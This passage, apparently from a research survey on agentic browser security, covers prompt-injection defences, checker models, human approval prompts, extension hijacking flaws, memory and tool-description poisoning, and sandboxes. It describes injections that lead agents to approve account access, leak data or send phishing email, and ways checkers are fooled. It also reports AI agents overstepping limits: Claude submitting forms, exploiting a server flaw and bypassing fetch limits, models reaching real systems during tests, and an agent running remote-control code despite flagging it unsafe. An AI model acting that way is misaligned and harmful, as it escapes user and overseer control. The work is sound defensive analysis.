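Labelling a site by hand may not take long, since the researchers needed 15 to 30 rules to cover the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com or Reddit. They also tested whether a model could write the rules after software had removed all text from the page, so that an injection could not influence the model. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed 5.8 per cent on Booking.com and 8.5 per cent on GitLab. A guarantee requires every label to be right, so even these rates, which are low for a classifier,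 are too high.

SPIDES also assumes that users have accounts only on sites they have listed as trusted. Suppose a user has an account on a small forum but forgets to list the forum. SPIDES treats the private messages there as public and does not account for the possibility that a click could use the person's account. An injection could then make the agent delete a post without a request for approval.

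The list of readers can also be too coarse. Because it contains origins rather than people, it cannot distinguish a private document from one on the same site that anyone can read. SPIDES also assumes that typing has no serious effect until the agent submits a form. If a site saves and publishes text as someone types, an agent influenced by an attacker might leak private data between two documents without clicking a button.

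SPIDES works with text snapshots, which list a page's headings, buttons and other elements. Many agents, including those built with Google's Computer Use, use screenshots instead. A system for screenshots would have to hide every untrusted or private part of the image, including text inside pictures. Content masking can do this because it replaces the marked parts before the browser displays the page to the agent. SPIDES was not tested with screenshots or tools for uploading files.

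The result of zero successful attacks also assumes that users answer approval requests correctly. The researchers simulated an ideal user who approved every request in the ordinary tasks and refused any request influenced by an attacker. For the false-data attacks, another model judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. SPIDES guarantees that the agent will stop and ask, but real users can give the wrong answer, and they become less careful when software asks too often.

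### Inferring trust from the page itself

Website operators may never supply the labels. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that they have been slow to adopt even established security features, and that they often do not control everything on their pages. An advertising company's script can add a button to a shop's page as it loads, and the browser treats the button as the shop's own.

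His system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each part of a page. In a crawl of 1,270 home pages in September 2026, it attributed an average of 22.7 per cent of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 10 per cent under the browser's usual method. The usual method missed 90.3 per cent of the third-party elements that accepted text. SPIDES and content masking would use the wrong label for such an element if the site's operator did not know about it.

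INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a short log of the operations chosen so far, but without the text of any other element. The model decides whether the task requires clicking, typing or selecting something in that element. The surrounding software rejects actions that the element does not support, such as clicking a plain heading, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. An advertisement can therefore contain an instruction to click the shop's "buy" button, but the model cannot choose that button while it is processing the instruction.

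Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow any injected instructions. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent produced a step in the plan, and each of those steps would have needed the user's consent. Most involved a form or button the attacker had added, which can look like a normal part of the task when the model sees it alone. When attacks tried to copy data from elsewhere on the page, the conventional planner copied it in 63.2 per cent of cases and INTACT in none.

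The system would have interrupted the user over a third-party element in only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. But its median planning time was 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model's calls in parallel would reduce the 83 seconds to 12.5. A model used to compare the plans classified 3.7 per cent of tasks as having lost necessary functions through isolation, but the researchers did not run the plans to check whether they worked.

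INTACT also assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver, which can include reviews and comments written by strangers. The Reddit comment in the attack on Comet might therefore count as Reddit's own content. If so, INTACT would still keep the comment's text away from decisions about other elements, but would not ask for consent before clicking a link inside it. SPIDES and content masking would hide the comment if Reddit labelled it correctly.

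The tests covered planning on a single page and did not include attacks that span several pages. Showing the model one element at a time also prevents it from comparing values across elements, so it could not reliably choose the cheapest kettle from a list.

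## Who checks an action before it is carried out?

SPIDES, SOPGuard and INTACT hold back some actions until the user approves them. Chrome and Brave also use a second model to check actions. Software can guarantee that an action runs only if it passes these checks, but not that the second model or the user will make the right decision.

### What the checkers in Chrome and Brave see

Chrome's checker, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model built with Gemini. It reviews each action after the main model plans it and before Chrome carries it out. According to Parker, it receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt, and an injection in a customer review makes the main model propose opening the user's email. The critic doesn't receive the review. It only has to judge whether opening the email helps the user buy a T-shirt.

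If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

Brave gives its alignment checker the standing instructions, the user's request and the main model's response, but not the web page. If the checker finds a mismatch, the browser warns the user and continues only with their explicit permission. The user can therefore approve a legitimate task that the checker flagged by mistake, but also a real attack.

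### How an attack can still reach the checker

Parker writes that the critic cannot be "poisoned directly from the web". Brave warns that a malicious page can still influence the checker indirectly, through the main model's output, which the checker reads. For example, an injection might make the main model claim that the user has already agreed to a payment. Brave concludes that keeping the page away from the checker reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

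Chrome's critic receives less information, which gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it, but Parker does not list what the metadata contains. A checker must see an email's recipient and text to tell whether the email leaks private data, and the main model writes both after reading the page.

Anthropic took isolation further in auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, which may contain injections, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the checker to allow something dangerous. When Anthropic put both back, the checker got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the checker missed the fewest dangerous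 actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

If the agent proposes to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, Anthropic's checker lacks the context to determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, a browser's checker could confirm that the user wanted to pay an invoice, but not that the account number came from the real invoice.

### How often checkers make mistakes

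Neither Parker nor Brave gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The available figures come from coding agents and a research prototype.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a checker in OpenAI's coding agent Codex that reviews only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a prototype that checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. DeAction quickly passes actions that are clearly part of the task and analyses the rest in more detail. Unlike Chrome's critic, it looks at the screen, so an injection there can reach it directly.

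| Checker | Harmful or off-task actions missed | Acceptable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | 23.2% of 1,000 | About 6.8% of 1,264 |

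The 17 per cent represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might, for instance, treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

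Auto-review caught 99.3 per cent of synthetic injections designed to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That fell to 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletions and tampering, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to give deterministic guarantees.

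The false-alarm rate for DeAction follows from its precision of 89.9 per cent and recall of 76.8 per cent. It correctly flagged 768 actions, so it must also have wrongly flagged about 86 acceptable ones. If a checker wrongly flags 6.8 per cent of actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 20 actions is 1 − 0.932²⁰, or about 76 per cent. In practice the rate varies greatly with the agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on harmless tasks, DeAction raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with agents that used both screenshots and a list of page elements, but in only 5 of 60 with agents that used screenshots alone.

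A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much a checker adds to a model's own resistance to attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts when Codex had full access, and in 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. Auto mode stopped every attack on three Claude models, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even without safeguards, so the checker had little left to stop. The test did not cover the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

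### When Chrome asks the user

Chrome has three triggers for asking the user to confirm a step.

| Trigger | What decides whether to ask |
|---|---|
| The agent is about to open a sensitive site, such as a bank or a medical service | A fixed list of sites |
| The agent needs Google Password Manager to sign in | A fixed permission step in the browser |
| The agent is about to buy something, send a message or do something else with serious consequences | Largely a model's judgement |

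The first two triggers work even if an injection has taken over the main model, but they fire only when the agent arrives at a listed site or signs in with a saved password. If the user is already signed in to a shop that is not on the list, only the third trigger can stop the agent before it places an order.

For that trigger, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", and compares the mechanism to Chrome's other safety classifiers. According to Google's help page, the agent aims to ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data, submits forms or schedules events. It may leave the user to complete a payment, accept terms or create an account. In January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy or post button themselves.

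Berschadski makes a stronger claim to business customers, telling them that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. This is consistent with the help page if Chrome always pauses for approval once it has classified an action as high-stakes. But Chrome can misclassify an action, and Google warns users that the agent may complete a purchase without their permission.

A model can also take a harmful action when it has the information that shows the harm. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate computers. Agents running a DeepSeek model always loaded the page with the fact that made an action harmful before they had to decide whether to confirm it. They still confirmed the action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

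Google calls user monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. More people now have to monitor the agent, because Google is extending the feature to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India, as McNeal (2026) reported on 4 December in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

Brave prompts the user only for actions that its alignment checker flags, rather than for each site, though it may reconsider after hearing from users and researchers. Having fewer prompts makes each one more meaningful, but the user is no longer an independent safeguard, because if an attack fools the checker, the user is never asked.

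### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Its earlier account of auto mode put the rate at 93 per cent. Most of the commands are safe, so a high rate does not prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look more closely at a plan than at a single command.

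Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

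The testers would have added little to the checker. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. However, the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that auto mode could replace prompts. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans.

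People supervising everyday tasks did better, but still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

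Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. When a model handled the routine actions and referred ten to participants, including all seven unrequested ones, they approved 46 per cent of the seven. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This rate is harder to compare with the others because each person's rules determined which actions they were asked about.

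Some users stop answering permission prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the software approve actions automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Software that predicts permissions by learning from past approvals should do so cautiously. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that someone who keeps approving a type of action may be tired of being asked and may not want to grant a standing permission.

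### When the agent gives the consent

Many websites have their own confirmation screens. When another company's app requests access to a user's account, the service shows a page describing the request, with a button to approve it. The service assumes that only the account holder will press that button. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), Md Imran Hossen tested what happens when an agent is using the account.

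He built two scenarios on a local server. In the first, the user asked the agent only to summarise a page, and text planted on the page was meant to make it approve a third party's access to the account. In the second, the user asked the agent to finish setup work without naming any web address, and the planted text was meant to make it register an outside address that would automatically receive the account's billing events. The agents used the open-source framework Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5.

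With no defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals of access and 20 registrations). When a harmless note replaced the planted text, they did so in none of 92 runs. The agents approved access even though the approval page displayed an identifier containing the word "privileged" and one version included an instruction to review the request first.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task, not page text, could authorise a grant of access. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the planted text as untrusted and used standard terms for access requests, it succeeded in only 1 of 10. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a developer who tested only on the labelled pages would have thought the instruction much more effective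 than it was.

The defence that worked was a check on the service's own server. Before the agent starts, the server receives a list of what the task authorises, such as access for a named app to a named account. It refuses any request not on the list. A request for a summary authorises nothing, so its list is empty. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents still sent the unauthorised request and the server rejected it. In 73 runs where the user had asked for the action by name, the server let it through.

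The check also caught a mistake about which account to use. When the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all five runs, and the server refused. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent no request.

The 100 per cent success rate applies to two models and one planted text per scenario. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs on the earlier pages. The server also didn't require a fresh login, which some real services do before granting sensitive access. Most services lack the infrastructure that the check needs. The server must be able to identify when an agent is using the session, and it must receive the task's limits through a channel that web pages cannot influence. Hossen's software could extract those limits only from tasks with a fixed wording.

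If an agent can click on a web page, a click there is no longer evidence that the account holder agreed to anything. Consent has to be given somewhere the agent cannot act. A prompt in the browser's own interface meets this requirement if the agent's tools work only on web pages and no browser extension can forge the click. A code sent by email is not enough if the agent can read the inbox, as the attack on Comet showed. A confirmation on the account holder's phone would be harder for the agent to supply, as long as it has no access to the phone.

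The agent's report is also a poor basis for the user's consent. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the server blocked an approval of access, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve it. A user who followed that advice would complete the attack that the server had blocked.

### What makes a confirmation informative

A user can't judge whether to approve a click if the prompt shows only its coordinates, such as 450, 120. Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

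*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to improve approval prompts. In one example, the user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, so a prompt that shows only those details hides the problem.

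They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
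| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the effect is less certain. After adjustment, the last two prompts differed by 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points in favour of it to 3.8 points against. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

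For an agentic browser, these results support a confirmation prompt that shows the exact data, the recipient and the effect. Before a payment, the prompt would show the amount, the payee's account, the card and what the user is buying. The browser should take these details from the request it is about to send, because the agent's description may repeat an attacker's claims. It should ask for confirmation just before the action, and again if any detail changes. Chrome also shows users a plan before a task starts, but that plan cannot include a price or recipient that the agent has not found yet.

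Tracing the combined effect is harder than displaying a recipient. In the auditor example, the software has to trace the file back to the full invoice data. Hossain and colleagues' system for this kind of tracking detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Even a complete prompt may not help with false information. A tenant who sees a fraudster's account number can catch the fraud only by comparing that number with the landlord's real one.

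### More prompts, or fewer?

Some researchers and developers want agents to involve people more. Google advises assuming that website tools change something, which leads to more requests for confirmation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends deliberate friction to keep people engaged with an agent's output. It also suggests monitoring for signs of careless approval and rotating people between tasks before they tire. These measures suit a company with trained reviewers better than someone booking a holiday.

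Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe, because users who tire of them may switch to full access or write very broad rules. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 actions, and only three ended with a question to the user.

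*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A reviewer may read each of the first five requests carefully but is likely to approve an attack out of habit by the three-hundredth. This is a modelling study with no human participants, but the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers supports its assumption that reviewers tire.

In Yan's study, participants who received 10 questions were no stricter than those who received 18, so reducing the number of prompts may not help much. Both numbers may be too small to cause much fatigue, but there was no sign that people used the attention they saved to read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the informative prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short ones, so showing one before every click is impractical.

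The two sides mostly agree that a person should confirm actions that are serious and hard to reverse. Anthropic, which wants fewer prompts, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The harder disagreement is over whether a model or a fixed rule should select those actions. If a model selects them, the user gets few interruptions, but an attack that the model misses goes ahead without the user's confirmation. A fixed rule that requires confirmation before every payment or new grant of access avoids this weakness, but the browser must be able to recognise such actions. One way to do that is to check web requests, as ceLLMate does.

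## What must hold in the software around the model?

A fixed rule, such as ceLLMate's limit on the price of a purchase, is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. That software relies on the assumptions that a command in the user's name really came from the user, that nobody has tampered with the agent's stored memory, that tool descriptions are accurate, and that a web page cannot exploit a flaw in the browser. If one of these assumptions is false, the rule may work as designed and still help an attacker. For example, a permission system that lets the agent send any email the user asks for will also allow an email that an attacker requests in the user's name.

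### Commands that did not come from the user

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension. Many other extensions have permission to change the pages a user visits, and attackers have published malicious extensions that pose as AI tools.

In May 2026, the security company LayerX described a flaw in Claude for Chrome. The extension accepted any command from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program on the page had issued it. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore instruct Claude to act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account.

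By July, Claude for Chrome accepted only nine preset tasks from the site. The Hacker News (2026) calls the list a real improvement, because a page could no longer write Claude's instructions. But Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a real person had clicked to start a task. Another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, as Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026). Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for anyone who had let Claude act without asking, since Claude would then read the data silently.

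Manifold reported this flaw and a second one to Anthropic on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. According to TechRadar, both were still present in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* reports that Anthropic had closed both reports as resolved, but the threat feed OffSeq lists the click flaw as part of a broader issue that Anthropic is still tracking. Malwarebytes observes that the list of tasks restricted what someone could ask Claude to do without restricting who could ask. The list therefore limits the damage, but cannot guarantee that a request for one of the nine tasks came from the user.

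In September, Forever Security published a wider finding called BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that five products had the same weakness. In each, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page run by the vendor. Browsers don't let an ordinary extension send commands to that part directly, but they let extensions change web pages, and the vendor's page had no protection against this.

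| Product | What the extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | Read local files, take screenshots, switch on the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | Paid $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; paid $5,000 |
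| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid $900 |
| Claude for Chrome | Control the agent | Paid $600 |

These were demonstrations, and nobody had seen the attack used against real users. The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. Results differed between products largely because vendors had given their assistants different amounts of power. The extension could read files through Comet because Comet's agent could read them, whereas Edge's assistant gave it no such access.

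Gal Weizman, a researcher at the company, also found a route from the browser to the rest of the computer. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could send such commands as if it were the user, even to a different computer signed in to the same account. The extension could also press the approval buttons, because they appeared on a page it controlled. Anthropic accepted the report in May and said it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. On 4 November, Weizman wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until Dispatch was retired, and that two other Claude features share the design.

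All of these attacks require the user to have installed a malicious extension. Weizman notes that such an extension can already read sensitive pages and act in the user's signed-in sessions without an agent. The agent adds to the risk when it can do things the extension can't, such as switch on a camera, run a program or, in LayerX's case, access accounts that the extension had no permission to touch.

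*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs from the authority an agent has while it works. Vendors can patch the bugs, but patches don't reduce that authority. Even if Anthropic made Claude for Chrome reject every forged click, the agent would still have access to the same inbox when the next flaw appeared.

### Separate processes for pages and for the agent

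Lee and colleagues studied two agentic browsers and seven extensions and found a similar missing check deeper in the software (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). In these products, a trusted process runs the agent and receives the user's requests from the agent's panel, while separate processes display web pages.

This separation protects the user's request and the agent's stored data even if a malicious page exploits a browser bug and takes over the process that displays it. The attacker's code then runs in the wrong process to change either one directly. However, the two kinds of process have to exchange messages, because the agent needs the text of the page. Lee and colleagues found that most of the products trusted these messages too much, in two ways:

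- The trusted process did not check whether a message containing a user's request had come from the agent's panel.
- Processes that display pages could obtain stored data that they did not need.

In a test, the researchers exploited the missing check on requests to make BrowserOS fetch the abstract of an unpublished paper from a site where the user was signed in. With Nanobrowser, they combined both weaknesses to send a phishing email based on the user's earlier conversations with the agent, from the user's own account.

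The trusted process could easily check who sent a message, because the browser attaches the true origin from its own records, which a compromised page cannot alter. If the trusted process accepts requests only from the agent's panel, a page cannot issue one in the user's name, whatever code it runs. This guarantee holds only if the attacker has not also taken over the panel or the trusted process.

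Lee and colleagues recommend keeping stored data where only trusted processes can read it, and giving pages' processes only items on a short list, such as the user's colour theme. One extension, HARPA AI, kept its data in protected storage but let code in a page's process request it by sending a message. Another, Sider, sent the user's access key to code in a page's process only to test whether a model was available, which the trusted process could have done itself.

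The researchers reported the flaws to every vendor, but by publication only BrowserOS had addressed them. Its redesign may have fixed the original flaws, but it introduced a similar weakness. It moved request handling to a small server program on the user's computer, and that program also failed to verify who had sent each request. An attacker could now forge a request from an ordinary web page, without needing a browser bug.

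Verifying the sender does not stop indirect prompt injection, because the request does come from the user and the malicious text is in the page. Lee and colleagues therefore added a safeguard in which one model makes the plan without access to page content, and another checks each action against the plan and the user's request. They tested it on 100 web tasks with injected instructions.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
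|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89%, then 0% | 20%, then 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52%, then 0% | 27%, then 29% |

In BrowserOS, keeping page content out of the plan alone stopped 85 of the 100 attacks, and the checking model caught the other 15. The injections asked for only one action, opening a web address, so the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks. The agents also completed so few tasks that it is hard to judge how much the safeguard would hinder a more capable agent.

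### Memory and tool descriptions

If an agent has saved part of a malicious page, closing the page does not end the attack. *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 study by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, examined agents that keep notes in memory files between sessions. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's research page, *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, planting instructions in these files worked as an attack on both the current session and later ones. The attacks' success depended on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

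Memory can undermine safeguards that treat each session as a fresh start. SPIDES, for example, marks a new session's context window as trusted and tightens its rules only when the agent reads untrusted text. If the software loaded a saved note without a record that untrusted text had influenced it, the session would start as trusted with untrusted content already in its context window. To prevent this, the software has to save each note with a label that records whether untrusted text influenced it.

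An agent may also be able to alter its own program. Eykholt and colleagues examined the assistant OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. It usually ran with its user's privileges, and its main session was not confined by default, so it could change its own code and settings. An injection could in theory make it switch off its security features one by one. The owner would then need to restore the program from a clean copy, because deleting the assistant's saved notes would not undo the changes.

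In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno studied a related danger and showed that a poisoned benchmark could lead self-modifying coding agents to write insecure code later, on unrelated tasks. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reports that the attack worked on several research systems.

Tool descriptions are another source of text that software often trusts by default. The model normally receives the descriptions of all its tools before it chooses one. An instruction hidden in one tool's description can therefore affect how the model uses another tool, even if the model never calls the tool with the hidden instruction.

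A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. If the agent's software keeps a copy of the approved description, it can detect the change and ask the user to approve the new version. This supports a guarantee only that the agent won't use a new description without approval. It does not show that the original description was honest, or that the tool does what either version says.

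### What penetration testers found behind the agent

Some agents run on a company's servers, where the surrounding software includes the machine, its files and its network. The two penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues show what an attacker can reach if that software is designed on the assumption that the agent will behave. The assistant that diagnosed faults in GitHub code read the raw text of fault reports, so an attacker could hide instructions there that did not appear on the page a person would review. When an attack failed, the assistant also posted detailed replies, which would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

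The second system let customers build and publish their own agents, with tools that could run Python code. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run code through a debugging screen that bypassed the model, so even a model that always refused would not have protected the machine.

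Both systems gave the agent's code excessive privileges and did not restrict its access to files or its connections to outside computers. On the second system, the testers also found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some files remained from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

The developers of the GitHub assistant had relied on company infrastructure that already hosted other applications safely. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent could write and run new commands in response to a stranger's text. The existing monitoring did not help much either, because it checked for suspicious activity from outside and the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service.

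### What sandboxes and network limits guarantee

Eykholt and colleagues advise developers to treat all code that an agent runs as untrusted and to run it in a sandbox, as OpenAI does with Codex. The sandbox's guarantees hold even if an attacker writes every command.

| Limit | What cannot happen | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to listed folders only | The agent's code reads or changes other files | It damages or misuses files in those folders |
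| Connections to listed addresses only | The code contacts any other computer | It leaks data through a listed service |
| An account with few privileges | The code changes protected parts of the system | It misuses whatever the account may do |
| Storage erased after each session | Files left in the sandbox reach the next session | The code does harm during the session |

These guarantees hold only if the limits are correct, all the agent's code runs inside the sandbox, and the operating system has no flaw that would let the code escape. In the GitHub test, a network limit would have stopped the testers from connecting the assistant's server to one of their own, and a limit on storage access would have kept other customers' code out of reach. Neither limit would have stopped the assistant from recommending a harmful change to the code it was meant to repair, because recommending changes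 was part of its job.

A sandbox protects less in an agentic browser, because the user's most valuable data is usually in online accounts. It can keep the agent away from the user's files, but it doesn't stop a purchase or an email, which goes through a permitted connection to a permitted site. Limiting these actions requires other safeguards, such as Brave's separate profile or permissions that depend on the task.

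### Unintended actions without an attacker

A model can also run into these limits by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

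Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This differs from telling the model to respect restrictions or adding a rule to the page-fetching tool, because without a connection to the live web, Claude cannot submit a form on a real website, whether it has misunderstood the task or is deliberately looking for a way around a restriction. But a test without live websites is less realistic, and a company can't use the same remedy for an agentic browser, which needs the web to be useful.

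The guarantee also holds only if the connection is really closed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

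After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched the records of recent evaluations for similar problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach outside systems meant to be off limits. Anthropic did find sandboxes with incorrect settings, which models had used without compromising anything outside. In these tests, the sandboxes' settings were a weaker point than their enforcement.

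Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier may catch an open connection that everyone believed was closed, but it is probabilistic and can also miss one.

### Logs, testing and updates

When prevention fails, someone has to notice, stop the agent and work out what it did. Eykholt and colleagues found that ordinary system logs recorded an agent's interactions with the computer, but developers did not always record what the agent had read and how it had chosen its actions. Without that record, an investigator may see that the agent sent a file but not which web page prompted it to do so.

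The agent must not be able to delete the log. An agent like OpenClaw, which has the same privileges as its user, could erase any record the user could. If separate software writes the log somewhere the agent cannot access, an injection can make the agent misbehave but cannot make it remove the evidence. The log also needs protection, because it may contain private messages and page content. Lee and colleagues recommend encrypting stored conversations for a similar reason.

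Chrome gives the user a simpler record, a work log that shows each step as the agent takes it, and the user can pause the agent or take over. This helps only someone who is watching, and an agent can send a message faster than most people can read the log entry about it.

Users also need to be able to undo what the agent saves to memory. Brave allows this, which can stop a planted instruction from affecting later sessions. But the user first has to recognise that the memory is false or malicious, and undoing it won't recall an email the agent has already sent because of it.

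Companies can also look for weaknesses before attackers use them. Parker explains that Google's automated tests of Chrome begin with attacks written by security researchers. Language models then produce variations, and the system builds malicious practice sites designed to mislead the agent. Google concentrates on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and on those that could do lasting harm, such as making payments or stealing passwords. Engineers can check the attack success rate after each change to Chrome and quickly learn whether it has weakened a defence. But the tests cannot measure how Chrome would fare against a kind of attack that neither the researchers nor the models have produced.

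Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws, which brings in people with different ideas. Google offers up to $20,000 for a serious breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. The BragJack flaw in Chrome shows how this should work. Google fixed it in early January and Weizman published the details in March, so anyone who had updated Chrome was protected before attackers could read about it. Until the fix, though, users were running a vulnerable browser.

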